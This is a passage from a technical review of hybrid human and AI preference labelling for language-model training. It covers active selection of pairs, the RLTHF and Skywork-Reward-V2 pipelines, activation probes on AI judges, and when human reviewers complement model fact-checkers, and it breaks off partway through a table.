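Weighting can go badly wrong when a model is confident about its mistakes. Such a pair has a small chance of review but a huge weight if it is selected, so the estimate can swing widely from one sample to the next. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, found this with US post-election survey data. When they used a model trained on few examples, choosing people by the model's uncertainty gave noisier estimates than choosing them uniformly at random. They recommend blending the two:

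π = (1 − ρ) × π_targeted + ρ × π_uniform.

The value of ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is chosen to keep the estimate as stable as possible while allowing for errors in the uncertainty scores. On the survey data, the blended rule did better than either of the other two rules.

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) uses a similar safeguard for questions that people from different backgrounds answer differently. The method starts with a random batch of human labels, then collects more from the demographic groups whose answers the model predicts worst. It keeps some uniform sampling throughout so that everyone has some chance of being selected. A rule that always selects the 700 pairs with the lowest confidence gives the other pairs no chance of selection, and weighting can't correct for that.

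The rule for selecting labels may matter less than how the human and model labels are later combined. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) compared random selection, low-confidence selection, and a method that trains a small model to predict labelling errors, all for drawing statistical conclusions from model-labelled texts. Differences among the three were minor compared with the effect of how the researchers combined the two sets of labels.

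### Which pairs are most useful for training

A wrong label may do little damage, and correcting it may not improve the trained model. *ACT as Human* (2025) makes this criticism of earlier systems that send suspect labels to people. Research on active preference learning addresses the problem more directly by studying which pairs are worth labelling at all.

According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the original RLHF method kept several reward models and asked people about the comparisons on which these models disagreed most. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues for choosing pairs with only a small difference in reward, because they are the most ambiguous. If a reward model already predicts a choice with 99% confidence, a human label that confirms it adds little.

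In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) found that choosing pairs adaptively can help when labels are scarce. Their best method borrows from Swiss chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar records, and picks the pairs expected to be most informative. With few labels, it significantly outperformed the other methods, including random pairing.

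Adaptive methods choose new comparisons based on the results of earlier ones, which is awkward when a vendor delivers labels in weekly batches. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) therefore treats selection as a design problem in which the developer decides how to sample all the pairs before labelling starts.

The case for choosing uncertain pairs looks weaker when researchers test the trained model. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (*ActiveUltraFeedback*, 2026) had 30 open-weight models answer each prompt. A set of small reward models then estimated the quality of each answer and the uncertainty of that estimate, a selection rule picked two answers, and a model judge labelled the pair. The researchers used the labels to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and to train a separate reward model. The table shows the gains over the starting model on standard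 benchmarks, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Rule for choosing the two answers | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers likely to be the best (DTS) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One likely good, one likely bad (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |

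Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second as significant. By that standard, choosing uncertain comparisons was worse than choosing at random for fine-tuning and about the same for the reward model. The two rules that selected pairs with a large gap in quality did much better. Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs beat fine-tuning on 60,000 random ones, probably because a strong answer next to a weak one gives DPO a clear difference to learn from, whereas the label on two similar answers is close to random.

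These results are a problem for hybrid pipelines because the pairs most useful for fine-tuning are often those where the judge's labels least need human review. If the results also hold for human labels, developers may be better off leaving some near-ties out of the training data than paying people to settle them. However, no person labelled any pairs in the experiment, so it did not measure how much human corrections to near-ties would help.

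Sometimes selection makes little difference. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied online DPO, in which the model in training keeps writing new responses for the judge to label. The selection method picked the prompts with the most varied responses, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. This method had no consistent advantage over random selection, even with judges from the GPT-5 family, and made each training cycle take about 20 times as long.

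Large differences in reward helped Melikidze and colleagues but not Oh and colleagues, perhaps because the first group could choose among answers from 30 models of very different quality. In online DPO, both answers come from the same model and are usually closer in quality. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, selection did protect Gemma-2B, a small model, from the severe losses in general ability that occurred in some runs with random selection. They tested only one selection method and no model above 7 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

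### RLTHF step by step

In *RLTHF* (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback), Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used reward-model margins to choose labels for human review, then retrained the reward model on the corrections.

1. A judge labels every pair, using a description of the task, written criteria and, if the developer wishes, a few examples. The main experiments used GPT-4o.

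2. The developer fits a reward model to these labels.

3. The developer computes the margin of every pair and sorts the pairs from the highest margin to the lowest. On a graph, this gives a curve that falls from left to right.

4. The developer finds two points where the slope changes sharply. Pairs to the left of the first point, the "elbow", have large margins and mostly correct labels. Pairs to the right of the second, the "knee", are much more likely to have wrong ones.

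5. The developer finds the "reflection point", where the margin is the negative of the margin at the elbow. If the elbow is at +3, the reflection point is at −3. There, the reward model gives the judge's choice only about a 5% chance of being preferred. The developer reverses the labels beyond this point without asking anyone.

6. People label a batch of pairs, beginning at the reflection point and working back towards the knee.

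7. The developer builds a new training set from the human labels and the judge's high-margin labels. Each human label appears several times, usually four, so that the judge's far more numerous labels don't drown it out. Xu and colleagues call this amplification. The developer also leaves out doubtful judge labels, including some to the left of the knee, which is called back-off.

8. The developer fits a new reward model, ranks all the pairs again, including those left out, and returns to step 4.

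The back-off is large in early rounds, when many labels are wrong, and shrinks in later rounds to make the training set more varied. Before the first round, the user checks a sample of less than 0.1% of the data, taken from the high-margin end. If many of these supposedly easy labels are wrong, the judge has probably misunderstood the task, and the developer should rewrite its instructions.

Xu and colleagues tested RLTHF on two public data sets. HH-RLHF contains 161,000 training pairs from conversations with an AI assistant, labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. TL;DR contains 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. To concentrate the human labels, they ran the procedure on a random quarter of each data set, then used the last reward model to label the full data set. Each round added human labels for 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the full data.

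### How accurate the labels became

On HH-RLHF, the reward model's accuracy on separate test pairs rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the data. On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%. The researchers then used these reward models to label the full data sets and trained new reward models on those labels, which reached 91.8% on HH-RLHF and 89.6% on TL;DR.

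Having people label the same number of randomly chosen examples helped very little. With 6% of the data labelled by people, RLTHF gained 15.9 times as much accuracy per human label as random selection on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. The first ratio implies that random selection gained only about one point. RLTHF also made up for a weaker judge. GPT-4o mini started 2.6 points behind GPT-4o on HH-RLHF and 5.6 points behind on TL;DR, but with 10% human labels the two ended within half a point of each other.

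RLTHF gained 9.2 points on TL;DR with 7% human labels and 14.9 on HH-RLHF with 6%. Better targeting alone cannot produce gains this large. In the example of 10,000 pairs with 2,000 errors, 700 reviews cover 7% of the data, as in the TL;DR experiment. Reviewing random pairs fixes about 140 labels and raises accuracy from 80% to 81.4%, while reviewing pairs from a region where half the labels are wrong fixes 350 and raises it to 83.5%. Even if every reviewed label were wrong, correcting them all would raise accuracy to only 87%, a gain of 7 points.

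The test pairs were also separate from the training data, so human corrections could affect the results only through the reward model. Most of the gain must come from the retrained model generalizing from the corrected pairs to similar ones. This can work when the judge's errors follow a pattern. If the judge often prefers cheerful summaries that omit the main point, a few hundred corrections can teach the reward model not to prefer them. Correcting an isolated mistake has little effect on other pairs.

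Xu and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. These tests started from GPT-4o mini's labels and ran for five rounds. In the versions that used human labels, people had labelled 5% of the data by the end of the fifth round.

| Version | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, but no amplification or back-off | 75.8% | 76.0% |
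| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Retraining the reward model on its own selections achieved almost nothing without human labels. Adding human labels achieved little more without amplification and back-off, even though people were labelling the pairs that looked most suspicious. The reward model didn't change much until the corrections carried enough weight in training and enough of the wrong labels were absent.

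Using each human label once, without amplification, gave weak results in the early rounds, but repeating each label eight times led to overfitting in the later ones. Spreading the human labels over several rounds improved accuracy by up to 4.2 points over collecting them all at once. Very small batches had no clear advantage, so Xu and colleagues suggest splitting the budget into about two batches.

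### Where the human labels came from

Nobody reviewed any pairs for these experiments. When RLTHF needed a human label, Xu and colleagues took it from the existing data, which they had already altered. According to an appendix, both data sets contain many labelling mistakes. To reduce them, the researchers trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label that didn't match the model's prediction. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. The altered labels served as the correct answers in all the experiments.

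Some of the reversals probably corrected mistakes, but the procedure makes RLTHF's task easier. A reward model had already removed the labels that did not fit a pattern it could learn, and RLTHF then used another reward model to recover the rest. The reported accuracies therefore measure agreement with the altered labels, not with people's original choices. A model that matches 89.6% of the altered HH-RLHF labels would match only about 70% of the original ones if its errors were spread evenly.

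Xu and colleagues also used the labels to train a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO. The table shows how often its responses beat those of the same model before DPO, when it had only been fine-tuned on example answers.

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, after reversals | 55.7% | 60.2% |
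| All human labels, as originally collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |

RLTHF did better than the full set of human labels. Xu and colleagues attribute this to back-off removing noisy labels. Each figure comes from about 4,000 test prompts and has a margin of error of roughly 1.5 points, so RLTHF's lead of 2.1 to 2.4 points over the altered human labels could partly be chance. Its 8.9-point lead over GPT-4o's labels on HH-RLHF is much clearer.

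Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged which responses won. Xu and colleagues chose it instead of a GPT model to reduce the risk of self-preference, and asked it to favour concise answers because model judges tend to reward length. Claude could still share other preferences with GPT-4o, and the researchers did not check its verdicts with human evaluation.

With real reviewers, the results could be better or worse. Xu and colleagues expect people to make fewer mistakes when they have fewer pairs to label. But RLTHF would give reviewers unusually difficult pairs, and amplification would repeat each mistake four times in the training data.

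## Using a small human-checked set to guide the model's labels

RLTHF spread human corrections to unreviewed pairs by retraining a reward model. Developers can also use a small set of gold labels as worked examples in the judge's prompt, to find the kinds of pair that a reward model gets wrong, or to train a filter for labels that nobody will review. If they have access to the judge's weights, they can use gold labels to train a small classifier on the judge's internal activations.

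In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Skywork AI combined prompt examples, error-finding and filtering to curate SynPref-40M, a collection of 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models had written the prompt, the responses or both in over 99% of the pairs. The team used the roughly 26 million pairs that remained after curation to train eight reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

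Besides gold labels, the pipeline uses silver labels, made by AI judges with gold examples in their prompts. Liu and colleagues say fewer than 500,000 pairs, or less than 2% of the curated set, were fully verified. The true number may be much lower, because a team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total.

### How people verify the gold labels

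Before anyone reviews a pair, language models describe it with five attributes: the type of task, whether the preference is objective, how controversial it is, which qualities the user probably wants, and a guideline for choosing between the responses. For the user panicking about a presentation, the guideline might favour a reassuring reply with one practical step. When people checked 500 sets of attributes, they accepted 96.2% of the task types and 87.4% of the objectivity labels, and rated the guidelines 4.03 out of 5 on average.

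An annotator reads the conversation, both responses and the attributes, corrects the attributes where necessary, and picks a response. Under the protocol, annotators must use a search engine to check factual claims and have a language model run any code. They may consult models such as GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro on other questions, but must make the decision themselves. For many objective pairs, a model judges each response correct or incorrect before the annotator starts. Each label takes between ten seconds and five minutes and costs $0.10 to $0.70, less than Lambert's estimate of $1 or more.

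People and models therefore produce these "human" labels together. Liu and colleagues defend this by arguing that their annotators were not experts in every kind of mathematics and code, and that models with search tools often checked such answers more reliably. Annotators discard a pair if they cannot tell which response is better, and objective, uncontroversial pairs get priority. This keeps the gold set clean but leaves fewer gold examples for questions of taste like the presentation pair.

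### Stage 1: finding weak spots and labelling similar pairs

Stage 1 starts from an existing set of 80,000 pairs and runs for eight rounds. Each round has the same steps.

1. The developer trains a reward model on the silver labels and keeps the version that best predicts the gold labels.

2. The reward model scores both responses in every gold pair. The scores give p, the Bradley-Terry probability of the response people chose.

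3. For each gold pair, the developer retrieves up to k similar pairs from a pool of unverified data. An embedding model converts each conversation and its attributes into a list of numbers, and pairs with similar lists count as similar.

4. For each retrieved pair, the developer searches the gold set for similar pairs and adds up to eight of them, with their human labels and attributes, to the judges' prompt.

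5. Several language models label the retrieved pair. Each answers more than once, and the developer combines the answers within each model and then across models. The order of the two responses is random.

6. The new labels join the silver set, and any pairs that people have verified in the meantime join the gold set.

The number of pairs to retrieve depends on how badly the reward model did:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

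k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5.

Suppose the reward model gives the human choice a probability p of 0.7. Then 8 × 0.3 = 2.4, which rounds up to three, so the developer retrieves three similar pairs. The rule gives one pair at p = 0.95 and four at p = 0.51, but eight at p = 0.5, so a wrong prediction always brings in at least twice as many pairs as a correct one.

This rule can find errors that a low-confidence rule would miss, because someone has already labelled the gold pair. If a reward model gives the human choice a probability of 0.05, it is confidently wrong, and the rule retrieves the full eight pairs. But the rule can only find weaknesses on the kinds of pair that the gold set contains.

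Suppose a gold pair concerns a user who is nervous about a job interview. The annotators chose the reply that first acknowledged the nerves, but the reward model preferred a brisk list of tips. The developer retrieves eight similar pairs, including the presentation pair. When the judges label the presentation pair, their prompt includes the interview pair and its human label, which makes them more likely to choose response A. If the annotators had preferred the list of tips, the judges would be more likely to choose B.

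Stage 1 produced about one million labelled pairs. The judges label the pairs that look most doubtful, whereas in RLTHF people label them.

### Stage 2: filtering by agreement

The remaining tens of millions of pairs already had labels from their original sources, and no person reviewed any of them in Stage 2. The best reward model from Stage 1 scored each pair. The judges relabelled a pair only if the model gave the original choice a probability of 0.5 or below, and their prompt again included retrieved gold examples.

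Liu and colleagues also trained a separate "gold reward model" on the human-verified pairs alone. A pair stayed in the data only if its original label matched the preference of the gold reward model and that of either the judges or the best Stage 1 reward model. This filter removed about 14 million pairs. For an experimental model, the researchers reversed labels in this discarded pool and added the reversed pairs to the training data.

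They then had people check random samples of the kept and the reversed labels. The table shows how often people agreed with the filter's decision, and how two of Skywork's earlier reward models did on the same task.

| Reward model used as the filter | Kept labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model, 8 billion parameters | 69% | 57% |
| Earlier model, 27 billion parameters | 72% | 61% |
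| Both earlier models | 71% | 60% |
| Best Stage 1 model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold reward model | 84% | 88% |
| Best Stage 1 model and gold model | 86% | 92% |

Combining the two earlier models was no better than using the larger one alone, probably because they made many of the same mistakes. The gold reward model did nearly as well alone as in combination, so most of the improvement seems to come from the human-verified training data rather than from agreement between models.

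Liu and colleagues conclude that the filter reduces systematic errors instead of amplifying them. The table supports a lower error rate overall, but people still rejected 14% of the kept labels. If that rate held for all 26 million curated pairs, about 3.6 million labels would be wrong by the checkers' standard. The table doesn't show whether those errors are scattered or follow a pattern. A pattern is quite possible because the two reward models are not independent. One was trained on the gold labels, and the other on silver labels that judges made with gold examples in view. If the annotators tended to reward confident answers, both models could learn that tendency and give the same wrong labels.

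### How much the human labels contributed

To measure each part's value, Liu and colleagues ran several versions of one Stage 1 round. Every version used the same seed data and a random batch of unverified pairs, but curated the batch differently. They trained a reward model on each result and compared average benchmark scores. Curation by judges without gold examples raised the average score by only 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points over the seed model. Adding retrieved gold examples to the judges' prompts raised it by 0.9 points over judging without them.

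Another experiment varied the help annotators received. The same people labelled three separate but similar subsets, so that they could not reuse answers from memory.

| What annotators had | Score | Gain over the seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The same, plus model-written attributes | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Full protocol, with search and language models | 74.2 | +3.2 |

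Reward models trained on the three subsets already differed by up to 0.6 points before curation, so the gain of 0.4 from unaided annotators may not be real. Most of the benefit came with the attributes and tools, both of which involved language models. The experiment therefore supports careful verification by people with good tools, but provides little evidence for simply asking someone which response they prefer.

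Both experiments covered a single round because repeating the whole pipeline for each version would have taken too long. An appendix reports one comparison over all eight rounds. The version without human guidance used the same accumulated pairs but filtered them with only a reward model and judges that had no gold examples.

| Curation after eight rounds | Rejected pairs dropped | Rejected pairs reversed and kept |
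|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | |
| Reward model and judges only | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Human-guided | 79.0 | 83.0 |

The gap between the last two rows is 4.8 points when the rejected pairs are dropped and 8.5 when they are reversed. Reversing the rejected labels helps only if most of them were wrong, and the unguided filter was apparently not accurate enough for that. The guided version also included the gold labels in its training data, so the gap combines their direct effect on training with their effect on the judges. The unguided version benefited from pairs that the retrieval rule had selected with the help of gold labels, which would have narrowed the gap.

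Liu and colleagues also had different annotators and judges relabel the gold set. Judges alone matched 75% of the objective labels and 63% of the subjective ones. Human guidance raised these figures to 87% and 77%, and adding retrieved examples raised them to 93% and 84%. People without language-model tools matched 81% and 76%. The test partly measures how well each method reproduces one team's way of working, because the reference labels and retrieved examples came from the same annotators, who used language models. The results therefore do not establish that guided judges are more accurate than people.

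### Performance of the finished reward models

The best standard model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven reward-model benchmarks. The strongest earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. The experimental version with reversed pairs reached 88.6. The amount of data alone did not explain these gains. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the seed model, while about 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

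A pool of all the judges, used directly on the benchmarks, averaged 86.0. The pool did better than the experimental reward model on the two benchmarks where answers are objectively right or wrong, and worse on the other five. The guided silver labels and the filter thus let a small reward model match or slightly exceed a large group of judges at a much lower running cost.

On Skywork's held-out set of human preferences, the 8-billion-parameter model matched people's choices on 81.2% of pairs, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o and 72.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because the test set is internal, the result may partly reflect conventions the annotators shared. Still, the set was labeled by people, whereas models generated most of the labels in the public benchmarks.

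The researchers also used the reward model for reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks after ordinary fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning raised this to 34.4 with the older 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and to 40.9 with the new 8-billion-parameter one, slightly above the 40.2 of Meta's official chat version. Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.0 after fine-tuning, 49.0 with the older reward model and 52.3 with the new one, compared with 51.2 for the official version. These comparisons change the quantity of data, its quality and sometimes the underlying model all at once, so they show that the pipeline as a whole works, but not how much the gold labels contributed.

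For developers with less money, Liu and colleagues suggest estimating the cost as

cost = c_gold × N_gold + c_silver × N_silver + c_filter × N_filter,

where each c is a price per pair and each N a number of pairs. They assume $0.50 for a gold label, $0.05 for a silver one and $0.01 to filter a pair in Stage 2. At those prices, $50,000 pays for 50,000 gold labels, 250,000 silver labels and the filtering of 1.25 million pairs. Their own example is too optimistic: its 50,000 gold and 500,000 silver labels already use up the $50,000, with several million pairs still to filter.

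Annotators had to follow the guideline for each pair instead of stating their own preference. This made the labels more consistent but, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, may have excluded minority preferences. A larger budget can't solve this limitation, and the judges then applied the same guidelines to millions of other pairs.

### Reading the judge's activations with a probe

Gold examples in a prompt can only influence the verdict that the judge writes. A probe bypasses the verdict. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

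P(A is better) = sigmoid(w · h + b).

Here h is the list of activations, and the developer fits the weights w and the constant b to the gold labels. The judge itself does not change, so a few hundred labels can be enough.

Mukherjee and Sitaram, who found that judges' activations often contained a better answer than their verdicts, also tested whether probes make good use of a small number of labels. They applied the model's own final output step to each layer's activations to measure how strongly that layer already favours response A or B. Their probe combines these measurements, averaged over both orders of the responses, and has only 41 adjustable numbers for a judge with 40 layers.

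With 256 human labels, the probe averaged 68.2% accuracy across six judges and four benchmarks. Accuracy was 56.8% for the judges' ordinary verdicts, 58.1% for a majority vote over five samples, 60.0% for averaging over both orders, and 61.7% with a prompt telling the judge to ignore length and position.

The results behind this average varied widely by benchmark. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs and RewardBench 2, the probe led the other methods by 17 to 21 points. On JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena, it had no advantage and was often slightly behind. The probe tended to help more where response length better predicted the human label. Mukherjee and Sitaram measured how well length predicts the label with a classifier that received only the lengths of the two responses. Across eight benchmarks, the classifier's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the probe's gain, and they suggest using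 a probe only where that accuracy exceeds about 75%. This test uses the same few hundred labels and doesn't require access to activations.

On the two benchmarks where the probe helped most, the length classifier was more accurate. It scored 80% against the small probe's 75.8% on LLMBar, and 96% against a larger probe's 90.7% on RewardBench 2. The probes may have succeeded there partly by learning which response length tends to be preferred. The LLMBar probe stayed above chance when the researchers controlled for surface features, but a developer who skips such controls could mistake a length rule for better judgment.

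The probe also failed in several settings. When judges scored one response at a time against a rubric, reading their activations gave no benefit. A probe fitted on LLMBar and applied to RewardBench 2 without new labels did 29 points worse than the judge's own verdicts, so each new kind of data needs its own gold set. In a test with four judges, fitting a probe to 256 labels reduced accuracy on safety pairs from 66.7% to 59.2%.

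In the same test, developers with enough computing power to train the judge would have got better results by doing so than by using the probe. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights, raised average accuracy over three benchmarks from 55.0% to 72.4%, while the probe reached 63.4%. The probe beat full fine-tuning of one 24-billion-parameter judge on 3,349 labels, by 75.3% to 65.9%. But the researchers had not tuned that training recipe, and do not claim that probes beat fine-tuning in general.

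Better labels also improved a trained policy, most clearly on LLMBar. Mukherjee and Sitaram used DPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same pairs with three different sets of labels. On 80 held-out pairs, the model matched the human preference 46.3% of the time after training on the judge's verdicts, 78.7% with probe labels and 82.5% with human labels. On RewardBench 2, where training on the verdicts already gave accuracies above 90%, probe labels added about 1 to 2.5 percentage points.

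### From 500 labels to 50,000

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, relied much more heavily on probes. They wanted to adapt models to groups, such as cultural minorities, whose preferences a standard judge may not know and for whom large-scale labelling is too expensive. They trained a probe on 500 labelled pairs and used it to label up to 50,000 others for preference training. The probe reads activations from three layers near the middle of the model at the last token of each response, scores the responses separately, and labels the higher-scoring one as preferred.

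The table shows how often this probe, fitted to the small model Qwen 3 0.6B, matched the original labels in three data sets. It also shows results for that model and a much larger one acting as judges, and for the small model fine-tuned as a classifier on the 500 labels.

| Labeller | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model as judge | 49.6% | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| Probe on the small model | 57.7% | 75.3% | 62.1% |
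| Small model fine-tuned as a classifier | 56.5% | 85.5% | 57.2% |
| Qwen 3 14B as judge | 47.2% | 89.9% | 71.2% |

The small model was useless as a judge, but its activations contained information about which response was preferred. The larger judge did better than the probe on Nectar and UltraFeedback, but GPT-4 produced the labels in those data sets, so another capable model is likely to reproduce them. Only HH-RLHF measures agreement with human preferences, and the probes reached 58 to 62% on it across the three model families.

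Galatolo and Beloucif argue that this is close to the ceiling, because HH-RLHF's labellers agree with one another only about 63% of the time. But a predictor can match individual labels more often than labellers match one another. If each labeller independently matches the majority view 75.5% of the time, two labellers agree on 63% of pairs, while a perfect predictor of the majority view would match 75.5% of individual labels. The probe could therefore have considerable room to improve.

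The fairest test gave both approaches the same 500 human labels from HH-RLHF. One model was trained directly on those labels with DPO, and the other on 50,000 labels from the probe. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters then judged 500 pairs of their responses. With Qwen 3 14B, the model trained on probe labels won 47.0% of comparisons and lost 28.6%, with the rest tied. With Llama 3.2 3B, it won 41.2% and lost 30.2%. For three other models, the difference was under four points, too small to distinguish from chance.

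The probe approach was still ahead for four of the five models when direct training used 1,000 human labels, but it was behind for all five when direct training used 2,500. At Lambert's price of $1 or more per label, the probe saves a developer perhaps $500 to $2,000 on this data set, which matters mainly where willing labellers are scarce.

DPO with probe labels clearly lost to direct training on all 50,000 original labels. IPO, a variant of DPO meant to overfit less to individual labels, did better on HH-RLHF, where training on probe labels beat training on all the original labels for three of the five models. But on Nectar and UltraFeedback, IPO models trained on probe labels lost to models trained on random labels in every case. IPO is probably unstable in this setup if random labels produce better models than informative ones, so its wins on HH-RLHF are little evidence of the probe's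 quality.

A small human evaluation adds to the doubt. Four annotators compared 250 pairs of responses. Galatolo and Beloucif report that the annotators' preferences pointed in the same direction as the automated judge's throughout, but the paper's tables show an exception. For IPO with Llama 3.2 3B, the annotators preferred the probe-trained model to both of the other models, while the automated judge preferred the other two. The annotators and the judge did agree when probe-trained DPO models were compared with DPO models trained on the full set of original labels. People preferred the probe-trained models in only about 21% of those comparisons.

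The strongest reason for using probes on minority preferences comes from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries, with information about their backgrounds. In pretrained models, the average activations for preferred and rejected responses differed, but this difference shrank or disappeared in versions of the same models that developers had already trained on mainstream preferences. If this holds more widely, a standard chat model may be a poor judge of minority preferences, and no prompt would fully fix that, but a probe on the pretrained model could still work.

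The follow-up test provides weaker evidence. The researchers fitted a probe to 500 labels from people aged 18 to 24 in Africa, used it to label about 27,000 pairs, and trained two models on those pairs with four methods each. In six of the eight cases, the resulting model's responses were closer to the ones this group had preferred than the responses of a model trained on all the group's own labels. The researchers measured closeness by similarity between text embeddings, which can capture topic and style without showing that anyone in the group would prefer the response.

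It is also unclear whether a probe's confidence can help decide which labels people should review. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that the probe's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones far better than the judge's own confidence on LLMBar, but slightly worse on JudgeBench and HH-RLHF. Galatolo and Beloucif kept every label, having found that dropping low-confidence labels barely improved accuracy and that the most confident errors followed no consistent pattern.

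In a pipeline that expands 500 human labels to 50,000, each human decision stands in for about 100 others. Galatolo and Beloucif warn that if the labellers come only from the most accessible or vocal part of a community, the probe will apply that subgroup's preferences to the whole community. Harmful preferences in the seed set would spread in the same way. Galatolo and Beloucif recommend auditing the seed labels before using them, which is feasible because a second person can check all 500.

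## Which errors human reviewers catch and which they miss

Human review improves a hybrid pipeline only if reviewers are right about enough of the labels the judge got wrong. Even reviewers with high average accuracy may not be, because they may make mistakes on the same items as the judge or accept a wrong label after seeing it. Three recent studies compared people, models and combinations of the two on the same questions, and combining them clearly helped in only one.

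### Opportunity and risk

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) asked people and models 3,957 questions about AI safety, such as whether an assistant's message is deceptive or whether a household robot should carry out an instruction. A committee of three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the committee's. The table compares these committees with Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model.

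| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Taking the human answer corrects an error on the 12.7% of questions where people were right and the model was wrong, but introduces one on the 15.5% where the model was right and people were wrong.

The model's accuracy is 49.8 + 15.5 = 65.3%, and the committees' is 49.8 + 12.7 = 62.5%. A perfect router, which picks a right answer whenever either source has one, would reach 49.8 + 15.5 + 12.7 = 78.0%. It gains the opportunity over the model and the risk over the people, so its gain over the better source is the smaller of the two:

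gain = min(opportunity, risk).

Researchers call it complementarity when people and a model together are more accurate than the better of the two alone. This requires their errors to fall on different items. In this study, people and the model often failed on the same questions. The opportunity was 12.7%, but it would have been 21.7% (62.5% × 34.7%) if their errors had been independent.

A real router also sends people some questions that the model would have got right:

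accuracy = model's accuracy + opportunity sent to people − risk sent to people.

Sending a random half of the questions to people would capture half of the opportunity and half of the risk, and accuracy would fall by 1.4 points. A useful router has to capture the opportunity while taking on less risk.

Some of the potential gain from routing may be luck that no real router could capture. If two people each toss a coin to answer yes-or-no questions, each is right half the time, and a perfect router choosing between them would be right 75% of the time. A real router couldn't match that, because nothing in the questions indicates whose toss will be right. The perfect router's score is therefore an upper limit, and it is a poor guide to achievable accuracy on questions where both sources are close to guessing.

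### Sending uncertain fact checks to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found a clear gain from routing. The Google DeepMind team used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label served as the reference.

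The model was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had fine-tuned on fact checks written by people. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted runs. They took the most common verdict as the model's answer and the share of runs that agreed with it as its confidence.

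For comparison, 475 people recruited through Prolific, who were not selected for fact-checking skill, rated the sentences without help. About five or six people rated each sentence. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 80.6% (an appendix gives 84.7%), while the model was right 87.7% of the time.

The router used the model's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and the human majority otherwise. This gave people 280 sentences, on which they scored 71.3% and the model only 60.5%. The gain follows directly:

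(71.3% − 60.5%) × 280 = about 30 more correct answers

30 / 1,918 = about 1.6 points

87.7% + 1.6 = 89.3%.

In a later round, reviewers also saw the search results and quotes the model had found, but not its reasoning or verdict. Their majority votes on the same 280 sentences were right 84.5% of the time, giving about 67 more correct answers than the model and raising the accuracy of the whole set to 91.3%.

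Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold on the same sentences they tested on, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new data. The gain doesn't depend on using exactly 0.62, since a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the model.

A bigger limitation is that more than half of the model's errors never reached a reviewer. Of about 236 errors, about 111 were among the 280 sentences that people checked. The other 125 or so were among the 1,638 sentences on which the model was more confident. Even if the reviewers had made no mistakes, overall accuracy would have risen to only about 93.5%.

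### What to show the reviewer

Jain and colleagues then varied what reviewers saw. One group worked unaided, and nine groups each saw a different selection of the model's output. Each group had about 72 people. The table shows how individual reviewers in the main versions did on the 280 uncertain sentences, split by whether the model's verdict was right. "No clear change" means the difference from the unaided group could be due to chance.

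| What reviewers saw | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 71.3% | 61.5% |
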